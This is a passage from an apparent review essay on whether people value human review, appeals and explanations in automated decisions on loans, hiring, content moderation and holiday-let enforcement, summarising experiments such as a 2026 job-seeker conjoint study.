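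John could get a proper hearing about his camera even if the system had no freedom to depart from the rules. The shop had promised a refund for damaged goods, and the parties disagreed only about whether the camera was damaged. If John pointed out a smudge that the system had missed, and this led to a refund, he would have had voice in the instrumental sense, although no room to negotiate.

The parent who missed a loan payment while a child was in hospital is in a different position, because the record is correct and the bank's rule is clear. A system that transcribes the parent's story and then applies the rule lets the parent talk, but the story can't change the decision. The same is true of a human clerk with no authority to make exceptions.

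On the relational account, a human clerk might still help the parent by showing that someone in authority took the story seriously. When a machine with fixed rules conducts the whole process, nobody in authority may ever learn what the parent said. The recruitment firm avoided this problem because a recruiter with the power to hire reviewed what the applicant had told the AI. A bank could likewise send hardship cases to an employee who can make exceptions, or it could let the software make them within published limits.

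High fairness ratings are poor evidence that a hearing is genuine, because people can't easily tell whether a hearing could affect the outcome. John lost in every version of the court experiments, yet participants rated the procedure as fairer when he had spoken. Chen and colleagues recognise the danger that someone could design long hearings that never affect the outcome, to make a system look fair.

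*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes standards that do not depend on how people feel. People should know how to challenge a decision and get a prompt, impartial reconsideration, and reviewers should have the information they need, including details of the model where the reasoning depends on them. An organisation could also publish how often a hearing changes a decision. A rate close to zero would be suspicious, though it could also mean that nearly all the original decisions were correct. To find out, an auditor could submit test cases containing deliberate errors, have someone point out the errors at the hearing, and see how many decisions change.

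## Experiments on appeals: what kind of review people want

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested whether appeals improve how people see automated content moderation decisions, which determine the posts and accounts a social media platform removes. Its large online experiment compared several ways of contesting an unfavourable decision with a version that had no appeal. None of the appeals made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control, even though an appeal gives them a say and a second chance at a better result.

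This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix an impersonal system by adding an appeal button, although an appeal can still correct a mistake without changing anyone's opinion of the system. The users' written appeals suggest why their opinions stayed the same. Users argued that the decision in their own case was wrong, but they also objected to the platform moderating content at all, to its use of automation, and to the inconsistency of the whole system.

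A reviewer who looks again at one post can deal only with the first of these complaints. Some of these users wanted the platform to change its rules for everybody, which no reviewer of individual cases has the power to do. By contrast, all four possible requests from the borrower who missed a payment while a child was in hospital concerned that borrower's own case.

Many users also have reason to doubt that anybody will read what they write. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against a moderation decision and 245 had chosen not to. Most of the platforms allowed appeals, but some users reported that the platform told them they could appeal but not how. Others never got a response or a resolution, and were frustrated that no human stepped in. Some of those who hadn't appealed didn't know how to, or didn't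 expect a reply.

People with this kind of experience may not trust an appeal that an experimenter offers them. If they assume nobody will consider what they write, a better appeal form will probably not help much.

In a follow-up project, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) held design workshops to ask members of communities that had had trouble with moderation what they would want instead. Their paper, *Contestability For Content Moderation*, begins with the case of Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended while it had a "real name" policy. He had a good idea of what had gone wrong. Human review might not have solved his problem, because a reviewer with the same assumptions about what a real name looks like might well have confirmed the suspension.

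In their designs, the workshop participants asked for better communication and more compassion. They also asked for representation, meaning that people like them should have a part in how the platform makes its decisions. Compassion is part of interactional justice, but an individual appeal cannot provide representation.

### Choosing between two reviews

Ratings of an appeal do not show what people would give up to get a better one. Researchers can find out with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Suppose a bank has refused someone a loan and offers a choice of two reviews:

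| Feature | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A person | A computer system |
| Taking part | The applicant can only ask for a review | The applicant can explain and add information |
| Answer | In four weeks | Tomorrow |

An applicant who picks B might want the quick answer or the chance to explain, or might prefer computers. One choice can't separate these reasons, so the researchers ask many people to make such choices and draw every feature at random each time. Human and computer reviews then offer a quick answer equally often, and a chance to explain equally often. If people choose 60% of the human reviews and 40% of the computer reviews, having a human reviewer raises a review's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points.

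Statisticians call this figure an average marginal component effect. Wang and colleagues used it to compare features of AI hiring systems, including an opt-out and human review after a rejection.

The method is useful because the features usually occur together in practice. Human review tends to be slower than automated review and to allow more conversation, so an applicant who asks for "a human" may mostly want a conversation.

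Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, varied the same three things: who carries out the review, how they conduct it and how long it takes. People preferred a human reviewer, being able to take part and a timely answer. In a separate survey, respondents thought the fairest process was a human review in which they could participate.

Participants found a process the fairest because it offered the best chance of a favourable outcome or because it let the reviewer understand them and their situation fully and accurately. They also mentioned human involvement itself and dignity. The chance of a favourable outcome is an instrumental reason, dignity is a relational one, and being understood could be either, since an accurate picture of someone's finances helps them get a loan and also shows that somebody paid attention. People who wanted a human reviewer therefore wanted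 different things from one, and a single person may well have wanted several.

Conjoint experiments can rank the features of an appeal by how much they matter to people, but the ranking depends on the options the researchers chose. Suppose that in the example a human reviewer adds 20 points, taking part adds 15, and getting an answer tomorrow instead of in four weeks also adds 15. The reviewer then accounts for 20 of the 50 points, or 40%, and ranks first. Now suppose the slow review takes six months, and avoiding it adds 40 points. Speed then ranks first with 53%, and the reviewer's share falls to 20 of 75 points, about 27%, even though people value a human reviewer as much as before.

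An average can also hide disagreement. Suppose ten people choose between review by a human and review by a computer, and the reviews otherwise differ only in speed. Four people always choose the human. The other six choose the faster review, and prefer the computer when both are equally fast. If each review is equally likely to be fast or slow, the human will be faster a quarter of the time, so these six will choose the human in a quarter of their decisions. Overall, people choose the human 55% of the time, even though six out of ten prefer the computer when speed is equal. A preference for human review in a conjoint experiment may therefore reflect a minority who feel strongly about it. A bank with such customers might do better to offer both kinds of review than to give everyone the kind chosen more often on average.

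### What people would pay for a human

None of the three features in the loan example costs the applicant money. When people have to choose between a human decision-maker and other benefits, many choose the benefits. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports a study in which people often preferred an algorithm, especially when it offered some advantage. The relative costs and benefits affected their choices even more than relative accuracy did. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* gives the example of someone who badly needs a car loan and whose bank offers to send the application to either an employee or a computer.

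This study was about who should make the original decision, so it may not apply to appeals. Someone who has just been refused by a computer has a reason to try something different, which a new applicant doesn't. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which majorities say they want a human, because respondents are usually not asked to wait longer or pay more for one.

People also tended to stay with whichever decision-maker the researchers had first assigned to them. An organisation can therefore keep the number of human reviews low by making automated review the default. If only a few customers ask for a person, the rest may be content, or they may just not have changed the default.

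*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses submissions to an Australian consultation on the ethics of AI. Many respondents stressed the need for human review, but only a few noted that human reviewers can be biased, that they take time and money, and that an organisation may be unable to provide enough of them. Respondents mostly imagined challenging an algorithm's decision in the same way as a human's, and few considered whether the existing procedures would work.

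People who design an appeal process have to decide whether the reviewer should see the information the algorithm used. A reviewer who starts with the same file and the algorithm's score may simply agree with the score, while one who starts from nothing may miss a pattern the algorithm correctly found. Applicants who ask for a human probably haven't thought about this, but it could affect their chances more than how sympathetic the reviewer is. Whether reviewers actually catch mistakes is a separate question, which became important in the dispute over the drivers Uber dismissed.

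### Is a person easier to persuade?

People who think a favourable outcome is more likely with a human reviewer may be counting on persuading that reviewer. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that decision subjects want control over the process because it increases their chance of a good result, and that a human reviewer seems to give them more control because a human seems easier to influence than an algorithm.

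If this is right, people who generally like to be in control should especially want human reviewers. Lyons and colleagues found this in an online study, where people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants also thought it important to interact with the reviewer, because it gave them influence and ensured understanding.

The evidence supports the explanation but does not rule out others. Researchers cannot randomly assign people a strong desire for control, and people who have one may differ in other ways, such as being warier of new technology or more confident in conversation. They may also want to know exactly why the bank refused the loan, and think a human would explain it better. They would then prefer a human reviewer without hoping to influence one.

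"Influence" can also mean different things. An applicant can influence a reviewer by pointing out that the bank has confused two people with the same name, which corrects an error, or by winning sympathy with a sad story, which is negotiation or perhaps manipulation. A computer might handle the mistaken identity well. Lyons and colleagues' theory covers both cases, so the preference it explains could be a wish for accuracy, for an exception, or for an unfair advantage.

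Researchers could separate these reasons by telling some participants that the human reviewer must follow the bank's rules without exception. If people still preferred the human, the hope of leniency could not be the main reason. Researchers could also offer a computer system that accepts arguments and can change the decision. The participants in 2023 compared a human with an algorithm that seemed hard to sway. People who have since talked a chatbot into changing its answer may no longer assume this.

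Someone can prefer a human reviewer both because they expect a better chance of success and because review by a machine feels demeaning, so even a complete confirmation would not show that people want only influence. Interaction also matters for understanding, which suggests that at least some participants had more than one reason.

### Oversight that most applicants never notice

A company can have an employee supervise the system and step in when something looks wrong, without waiting for anyone to appeal. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments on this kind of oversight, including one that Yurrita published with other colleagues in 2023.

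The 2023 experiment had 267 participants and concerned loan applications, some with high stakes and some with low. The researchers varied whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Explanations improved informational fairness, the feeling of having received adequate reasons. The chance to contest the decision improved procedural fairness. Both were associated with a higher overall rating. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

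The form of the oversight may explain this. A person supervised only the cases in which the system had low confidence in its output. If one application in ten were a low-confidence case, nobody would look at the decisions on the other nine. An applicant who wanted a human to consider their circumstances would gain nothing unless their case was among those flagged. The system could also be wrong with high confidence, for example about someone whose illness was not recorded in the data.

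However, this cannot be the whole explanation. Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Ruotong Wang and others that found no significant difference either, even though a human supervised every algorithmic decision. People may see supervision as quality control that serves the bank more than the applicant. A supervisor does not necessarily speak to the applicant or have any information about them beyond what is in the system. By contrast, a chance to contest the decision gives the applicant an active role.

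The 2023 result on contesting decisions seems to contradict the experiment on content moderation, in which no form of appeal helped. One difference is that loan applicants can usually accept that a bank must refuse some people, whereas some social media users rejected the whole idea of moderation. The measures may also matter. Researchers often adapt Colquitt's procedural scale for algorithms, and some of its questions are about having a say, so a process that allows appeals scores better almost automatically. This doesn't happen with a single question about whether the decision was fair.

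Participants in the loan experiment also saw drawbacks in human involvement. Their comments showed a tension between involving people and getting a timely decision, and another between considering personal circumstances and treating everybody consistently. The second tension had also come up in the 2019 workshops.

### Holiday lets in Amsterdam

Yurrita and colleagues then asked what people want from the person who intervenes. They chose a public authority instead of a bank because a dissatisfied customer can change banks, but a resident cannot choose another city council. They also point out that automation changes when an official hears about somebody's circumstances. An official who deals directly with the public can consider those circumstances while making the decision. When an algorithm decides, the circumstances often come up only afterwards, when the person affected complains.

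Amsterdam requires residents to meet certain conditions and notify the city before they let their homes to tourists. Neighbours and rental platforms report suspected violations, and the city's staff investigate. The city proposed an AI system that would decide which reports to investigate first, using data about the owner, the building and earlier cases of illegal housing. The pandemic delayed the data collection, and the system was not yet in use when Yurrita and colleagues wrote their paper.

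In July and August 2023 the researchers interviewed 21 people who let their properties to holidaymakers, nine of them in the Netherlands and seven in Spain. Such a system might one day rightly or wrongly flag any of them, so they had more at stake than most participants in experiments on fairness. The researchers sorted their comments using a model from organisational psychology with three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy:

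- Ability is having the skills to make the decision well.
- Benevolence is meaning well towards the person affected.
- Integrity is following principles that the person finds acceptable.

The hosts were generally optimistic about the AI. Thirteen mentioned its ability to process data, and twelve mentioned its efficiency. They often saw it as a good way to decide which complaints to look into. But eight thought that civil servants could correct its errors, and one gave the example of a database that still contained an old licence. These eight wanted accuracy, which a civil servant could provide without speaking to the host.

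Other comments were about how people are treated. Six hosts thought an AI could not take account of context or let them discuss and argue their case. Three wanted civil servants to be empathetic and polite, and one of them asked for "a real person who is available to explain". Another host said owners might lie, but an official should still give them a chance to defend themselves.

These interviews show the range of people's reasons better than they show how much each reason mattered. The researchers did not ask directly about the three qualities, and in most cases the hosts didn't say which feature of the system had shaped their opinion, so the researchers inferred it from the transcripts.

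The researchers tested the result in an online experiment with 223 participants, who read about a city using a system to find illegal holiday lets. The descriptions varied in three ways: whether the system decided alone or together with a human, whether it used fixed rules or a model that calculated probabilities, and whether its data were public. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results.

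Only the human's involvement clearly changed how people saw the decision-maker. They rated a human and system together higher than the system alone for ability, benevolence and integrity, although the integrity result came from an exploratory analysis. Neither the source of the data nor the system's use of rules or probabilities had a clear effect of its own.

Yurrita and colleagues found that participants who thought the decision-maker capable and principled also rated the process as fairer. They found no such link for benevolence. Participants believed that a human had better intentions than a machine, but this did not seem to be why they found the process fairer. Earlier court experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had similar results.

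This is some evidence against the idea that people want human review mainly for its warmth. It is not conclusive, because people who rate an official as capable also tend to rate that official as kind, and a statistical analysis attributes most of the effect to whichever rating correlates most closely with fairness.

The experiment also found that participants who agreed with the rules on holiday lets tended to rate the process as fairer, possibly because they thought the decision-maker had more integrity. A city could appoint considerate officials and still seem unfair to hosts who think it should not regulate their homes. The social media users who objected to moderation itself were in a similar position.

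Yurrita and colleagues infer from this link between the decision-maker and fairness that improving the appeal may achieve little if people already think the decision-maker is incompetent. They advise organisations to change who decides and how first. Their reasoning could explain why some appeal processes fail, though they did not test an appeal in this experiment.

### All, some or none of the work

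Cities, courts and agencies that use algorithms usually decide how much of the work to leave to humans, rather than choosing outright between a human and a machine. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) varied the degree of human involvement in an online experiment at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn. They described three public decisions that depend on predictions: where to send police patrols, which students to admit to a school, and in which town to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four ways of making these decisions.

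| Procedure | Who analyses the case | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | A person, in depth | The person |
| High human involvement | The computer and, every time, a person | The person |
| Low human involvement | Usually only the computer, sometimes also a person | The person |
| Machine alone | The computer | The computer, and nobody can override it |

Participants rated the procedure with high human involvement as the fairest and the machine alone as the least fair. But adding an algorithm to a human's work raised perceived fairness, so people did not simply want as much human involvement as possible. The ratings fit Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's earlier suggestion that people might like a procedure that uses as much information as possible without giving up human control.

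The two middle ratings are more surprising. People rated an official who only occasionally studied a case almost as highly as one who always did so without a computer. They did not seem to care much whether a human did all the work or the computer did most of it, as long as a human could still decide. The later experiments on judges who consult an algorithm had a similar result.

Participants rated a procedure in general, though, without knowing the outcome of any particular case. Someone who learned that the official had not read their file might be much less forgiving.

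Beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference between the four procedures, which again suggests that people want a human partly as a check on mistakes. The rest of the difference remains unexplained. In the machine-alone version, unlike the low-involvement version, no human ever studied a case or could override the result, so participants may have disliked the lack of human judgement, the lack of any remedy, or both.

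The pattern was similar in all three settings, except that participants thought less of police predictions generally and rated human decisions about policing lower than those about schools or refugees. Distrust of the people involved may be the reason, since human review is an attractive safeguard only when people trust the reviewers. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that Black citizens were underrepresented in the local police department.

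### Why the experiments disagree

Some studies have found that human involvement makes a decision seem fairer, others that it makes no difference, and others that people often choose an algorithm instead. These results conflict less than they appear to, because "a human in the loop" meant something different in each study.

| Experiment | The human's part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, 2023 | Supervises cases in which the system is unsure | No detectable effect on fairness |
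| Holiday lets, Yurrita and colleagues | Decides together with the system | Seems more able, benevolent and principled |
| Public decisions, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Always analyses the case and has the final say | Fairest of four procedures |
| Public decisions, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Sometimes analyses the case and has the final say | Fairer than the machine alone |

Human involvement seems to matter more when a person clearly makes the decision with an algorithm's help than when the algorithm decides under a person's supervision. The low ratings for adjustable bonuses in the experiment by Newman, Fast and Harmon also fit this pattern.

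The results also depend on how many options participants saw. Yurrita and colleagues discuss an experiment by Nagtegaal, who asked public employees about decisions made by a human, an algorithm or a combination of the two. For complex tasks, the employees preferred the combination to the human procedure only when they saw both, not when each employee saw just one.

In the Oxford study, the style of explanation also mattered more when people could compare explanations. Comparison draws attention to differences, so someone who sees two loan reviews side by side will notice that one has a human reviewer, while someone who sees only one review may think mainly about the refusal.

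The conjoint experiments therefore make it easy for people to express a preference for a human, while studies in which each participant rates a single procedure can easily miss one. Both methods are valid, but they reflect different situations. A conjoint experiment is closer to the position of a customer choosing whether to opt out of automation, or a voter comparing two proposed laws. Rating a single procedure is closer to the position of an applicant who receives a refusal with a line at the bottom about the right to a review. That applicant may not think about human review until it is too late to ask for it.

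Experiments also differ in which human decision-makers they compare with the machine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite research by Marcinkowski and others in which students thought an algorithm would make fairer and less biased university admissions decisions than a human committee. In Nagtegaal's study, public employees preferred an algorithm for simple tasks and a human for complex ones that are hard to express in numbers. A human reviewer has little to add to a simple task, but a complex case may contain something the system could not record.

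"Fair" also has no fixed meaning in these studies. In a review by Starke and others, cited by Yurrita and colleagues, 14 studies measured fairness with single questions and 17 used scales originally written for human decision-makers. Someone who thinks a decision was accurate but cold could rate it high on a single fairness question and low on a question about respect. Adding a human might change only the second rating, and a study that included only the first question would then show no effect.

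## The job-seeker experiment of 2026: is human review valued only for fixing errors?

Suppose 100 qualified people apply for jobs through a system that wrongly rejects ten of them, and appealing to a person would reverse half of the wrongful rejections, or five. If the system wrongly rejected 30, the same appeal would reverse 15. People who want the appeal only to correct mistakes should therefore value it more as the error rate rises, but people who want it as a sign of their standing should not.

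Wang and colleagues tested these two predictions by varying the system's accuracy and the appeal independently. Most earlier experiments had kept accuracy constant, so they could not show whether the value of an appeal depended on it. Wang and colleagues published their hypotheses in June 2026, before they looked at the data.

### Choosing between two hiring systems

The researchers recruited 1,919 job-seekers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About a third were unemployed, and three-quarters said that an AI had evaluated them before. Eight times, each person chose which of two imaginary hiring systems they would prefer to be evaluated by. They were judging systems that would decide about them, whereas participants in the court experiments had read about a stranger called John Smith.

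A computer drew six features at random for each system. The AI could decide alone, screen applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or make suggestions to a human who decided. The system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. It also did or did not offer an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal to a person and an independent audit for bias. Here is one of the pairs, slightly shortened:

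| Feature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrongly rejects about 10% of qualified applicants | About 30% |
| Decision process | AI decides alone | AI suggests, human decides |
| Human option from start | Available | Available |
| Independent bias audit | Not available | Not available |
| Transparency | No explanation given | Meaningful explanation |
| Human re-review after rejection | Available | Available |

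Someone who picks System B accepts three times the risk of a wrongful rejection in return for a human decision and an explanation. When asked afterwards, 92% of respondents knew that the error rate had varied from one choice to the next, so few can have ignored it altogether.

### What people chose

The next table gives the average effect of each feature on a system's chance of being chosen.

| Change to the system | Effect, in percentage points |
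|---|---|
| A human decides after the AI makes suggestions (instead of the AI alone) | +28.7 |
| A human decides after the AI screens applicants (instead of the AI alone) | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| Appeal | +15.6 |
| Opt-out | +12.9 |
| Explanation | +12.8 |
| Bias audit | +6.8 |

Putting a human in charge of the decision affected choices about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. In the 2023 loan experiment by Yurrita and others, by contrast, a human who only supervised the system made no detectable difference.

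Having a human decide after the AI had screened applicants was almost as popular as having a human decide after the AI made suggestions, even though the human never sees applicants the AI screens out. Either respondents cared that a person was in charge, even if that person never read their application, or they didn't think through how the screening would work.

Adding up the effects gives a rough comparison of systems. Suppose an employer's AI decides alone and wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, but the employer offers both an appeal and an opt-out. If the employer switches to an AI that wrongly rejects only 10% and drops the appeal and the opt-out, the better accuracy adds 28.5 points. Losing the appeal subtracts 15.6 and losing the opt-out subtracts 12.9, for a total of 28.5, so the two systems score the same.

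The two systems would be equal only in popularity. Out of every 100 qualified applicants, the new system wrongly rejects ten and the old one 30. The old system would do better only if appeals and opt-outs together saved more than 20 of those 30, and respondents had no information about whether this would happen.

Wang and colleagues warn that the effects are not "marginal rates of substitution", the rates at which a person would exchange one feature for another. Each effect is an average, so an employer who swapped one feature for another could greatly please some applicants and anger others. Adding the effects together also assumes that a feature is worth the same whatever else the system offers.

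That assumption seems roughly right. The opt-out was worth the same whether or not a human was already involved. The appeal was worth about 2.5 points more with a human already involved, although the difference was no longer significant in a second kind of statistical model. This is the reverse of what one might expect, since an appeal would seem most useful to people whose applications no human has read.

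The preference for humans seems to have been widespread rather than driven by a determined minority. About 77% of respondents chose systems with a human more often than systems without one, though eight choices are too few to establish any one person's preference reliably. Respondents who had already been evaluated by an AI wanted a human about as much as everyone else did.

### Three times as many mistakes

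The option to appeal is the best test of whether people value human review only for fixing errors, because a rejected applicant can use it to get a mistake reversed. Offering an appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by 15 percentage points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, and by almost exactly the same amount when it wrongly rejected 30%.

Wang and colleagues estimated that the appeal's effect, which averaged 15.6 points, was 0.1 points larger at the highest error rate than at the lowest. If the effect had grown in proportion to the number of mistakes, it would have risen by about 15.6 points, from 7.8 to 23.4.

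Such a small estimate does not prove that nothing changed, because an experiment can easily miss a real difference. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test. They decided in advance that a change of up to five points in either direction would be too small to matter, then checked whether the whole 90% confidence interval, the range of changes reasonably compatible with the data, fell within those limits.

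| Feature | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Within five points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.2 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 | Yes |
| Explanation | +1.0 | −1.1 to +3.0 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +1.2 | −0.9 to +3.2 | Yes |
| Human involvement | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | No |

The five-point limit is a judgement, and fairly generous for an appeal worth only 15.6. But the appeal and the opt-out would also have passed with a three-point limit. Even at the top of its interval, the appeal's value rose by only about a seventh as much as strict proportionality would require.

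The results for the opt-out and the audit are weaker evidence. The opt-out leads to a human evaluator, but respondents were not told that evaluator's error rate, so they could not tell how much safer they would be. A bias audit checks whether mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others, so a system could pass it while making many mistakes about every group.

The effect of human involvement varied with the system's error rate, but not in the way the error-correction account predicts. A human added 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. If people wanted a human to catch the AI's mistakes, the figure should have risen. Wang and colleagues stop short of concluding that people care less about a human when errors are common, because the drop appeared only at the highest error rate and a different statistical model found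 no significant change.

Respondents may have taken the error rate to describe the whole system, including the human. If a person makes the final decision and 30% of qualified applicants are still wrongly rejected, that person is evidently not catching many mistakes, perhaps because they defer to the AI. This could explain the drop. It would also mean that most of the human's appeal had little to do with accuracy, since respondents still strongly preferred systems with a human when the stated error rate was the same.

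The researchers also made a comparison they had not planned. Only a human who receives suggestions can accept an applicant the AI would have rejected, so the preference for suggestions over screening should have grown as the AI made more mistakes, but it stayed at about three points.

### Other reasons for a steady value

The appeal's steady value fits the relational account, but people who care only about results could also have produced it. Respondents knew that an appeal was available but not how well it worked. They may have assumed that a company with a bad hiring system would also handle appeals badly. If they expected appeals to rescue 60% of wrongly rejected applicants when the error rate was 10%, but only 20% when it was 30%, an appeal would save six applicants in every 100 in both cases, and its value would not change. It seems unlikely that trust in appeals fell by exactly enough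 to cancel the extra mistakes, but some loss of trust could have hidden a modest rise in the appeal's value.

Wang and colleagues also mention the possibility that respondents took the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than the stated rate. An employer that invites appeals presumably expects its decisions to be upheld.

Applicants also have a self-interested reason, unrelated to errors, to want an appeal. The stated error rate covered only qualified applicants who were wrongly rejected, but applicants whom the system rejected correctly can appeal too, hoping that a person will be more lenient or notice some promise that the criteria ignore. This is the second chance that people in the 2019 workshops wanted from a second clerk, and its value doesn't depend on how often the system makes mistakes. In their original plan, Wang and colleagues described the test as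 comparing instrumental and non-instrumental reasons. The paper's narrower terms, "error-correction" and "performance-independent", suit the evidence better, because a wish for a second chance is instrumental but independent of the error rate.

Perhaps the most troublesome alternative is that respondents did not imagine using the systems at all. When comparing the systems in the eight tables, they may have given each feature a fixed number of points and picked the system with the higher total. Each feature would then keep the same value at every error rate, regardless of why people liked it. Respondents' indifference to how screening works is consistent with this. So is the opt-out's constant value, since the chance to request a human should be worth less when a human will decide anyway. However, the appeal was worth more than twice as much as the audit, so respondents were not simply counting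 the word "Available".

A follow-up could settle much of this by telling applicants how often appeals succeed. One employer's appeals might reverse half of all wrongful rejections and another's only one in 20. If applicants wanted the nearly useless appeal almost as much as the effective one, error correction could hardly be the reason. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that found a similar result in forecasting. People were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers, even when the adjustment allowed was too small to improve the forecast much.

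### Judging other people's cases

The preference for humans was much weaker in an earlier experiment that also varied performance. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed 9,030 American adults in the summer of 2022. Some respondents compared decision-makers that chose which defendants to release before trial, and others compared those that approved bank loans. Each respondent judged ten pairs. For one group, every pair consisted of a human and an algorithm.

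Respondents saw three figures for each decision-maker. In the court version, these were the share of released defendants who committed a crime, and the shares of low-risk white and minority defendants wrongly held in jail. The computer drew the figures from the same ranges for humans and algorithms, so neither performed better on average.

People chose the human slightly more often, in about 54% of comparisons for pretrial release (a gap of 7.6 percentage points) and 52% for loans (a gap of 4.3). The equivalent figure for job seekers is about 77%, calculated from the results that Wang and colleagues report. Systems in which the AI decided alone won 32% of their comparisons overall. About a third of those comparisons were against another AI-only system, where each had an even chance. To reach 32% overall, AI-only systems must have won only about 23% of their comparisons with systems that had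 a human.

This large difference may well arise because the job seekers were choosing for themselves, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to show it. The human assessing the job seekers always had help from an AI, whereas the judges and bank managers worked alone. People may also think that hiring needs a human more than lending does. Respondents in 2022 saw only performance figures, which probably encouraged them to focus on performance. Wang and colleagues could have isolated the effect of being the decision subject by asking a comparison group to choose systems for other people, but they did not.

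In the 2022 experiment, good performance could overcome the preference for a human judge. Participants were as likely to choose an algorithm as a judge if the defendants it released had a crime rate eight points lower and the two were otherwise equal. Equal treatment of white and minority defendants mattered much less. Even removing the largest possible racial gap in wrongful detention would not have made participants as likely to choose the algorithm as the judge.

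Beliefs about performance also seemed to matter. About a third of those judging the court cases thought that algorithms were both fairer and better at keeping crime down in the real world, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. The 40% or so who thought the same of human judges chose the human 63% of the time. So the preference for humans may largely have been a preference for whichever option people expected to do the job better, despite the figures they were shown. But Bansak and Paulson asked about these beliefs after the ten choices, and respondents who had repeatedly picked human judges may have said that judges were better to be consistent.

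When humans and algorithms competed directly in Bansak and Paulson's experiment, a higher crime rate or loan default rate counted against both about equally. The human's advantage was therefore about the same whether the decision-makers performed well or badly. This result resembles that of the job-seeker experiment, where human involvement kept most of its value. However, Bansak and Paulson did not run an equivalence test, so their result is weaker evidence that the advantage stayed constant.

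A British experiment had looked for the same pattern in public services. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people to choose between systems for processing visas and parking permits, each combining humans and AI in some proportion. The researchers expected more human involvement to make up for inaccuracy, high cost or a limited right of appeal. They found little evidence that it did, although people were more accepting of systems that were accurate or allowed appeals. People seem to have treated human involvement as a separate benefit rather than a way to compensate for a system’s flaws.

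Respondents in Horvath and colleagues' study generally preferred more human involvement, except in the scenario where officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, when they preferred less. This gives some reason to doubt that people who ask for a human always want one who can bend the rules. For parking permits, at least, many may worry more about what the official will do for somebody else.

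### When procedure has a price

Wang and colleagues presented the appeal, the opt-out and the other features as having no downsides. A real appeal takes time and effort, and a company that pays people to hear appeals may have less to spend on improving its system. People can value these features at every level of accuracy and still give them up if they make the system less accurate.

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 261 Americans how important it was that an AI's decisions could be explained, for systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. The decisions included hiring, insurance claims and vaccine allocation. People cared slightly less about explanations as accuracy rose, but even at 90% they rated them, on average, as more than moderately important.

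The researchers then gave other participants a slider that ran from an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants favoured accuracy. They favoured it more strongly when a decision had serious consequences or concerned something scarce, the same conditions under which earlier participants had rated explanations most important. The slider may exaggerate how readily people would give up an explanation for a small gain in accuracy, because an AI that is never accurate is of little use even if it can be fully explained. Nussberger and colleagues did not test appeals, and applicants might be less willing to give up an appeal than an explanation, since an appeal can change the result.

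The job seekers also made only hypothetical choices and could not refuse both systems. In Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, participants' decisions affected how much money they earned. They wrote a job application and decided whether to submit it or take a safe payment. They made this decision once for each of four evaluators: a human, ChatGPT, a human advised by ChatGPT, and ChatGPT advised by a human.

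Evaluation by ChatGPT alone reduced applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men, compared with evaluation by a human alone. These effects are far smaller than the gap between systems in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but the two experiments measured different things. A mild preference can decide a choice between two similar systems, whereas someone who wants the job may apply however the employer evaluates applications. Applications also fell when humans and ChatGPT worked together. Wang and colleagues could not have detected this, because every system they described used AI.

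Women who disliked competition were the most put off when ChatGPT alone did the evaluation. They applied least often, even though their applications scored higher than those of any other group. Irlenbusch and colleagues found that these women underestimated their chances.

Other people apply despite their objections. Wang and colleagues asked their job seekers whether an employer that used AI in hiring had the right to decide this way, and whether they would apply to such an employer. On scales from 1 to 5, answers averaged 2.85 on the employer's right and 3.24 on applying. About one respondent in 13 doubted that the employer had the right but intended to apply anyway. An employer that removes humans from its hiring may therefore receive nearly as many applications as before, including some from people who doubt its right to judge them this way.

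## Robodebt: an Australian debt scheme that removed the caseworker

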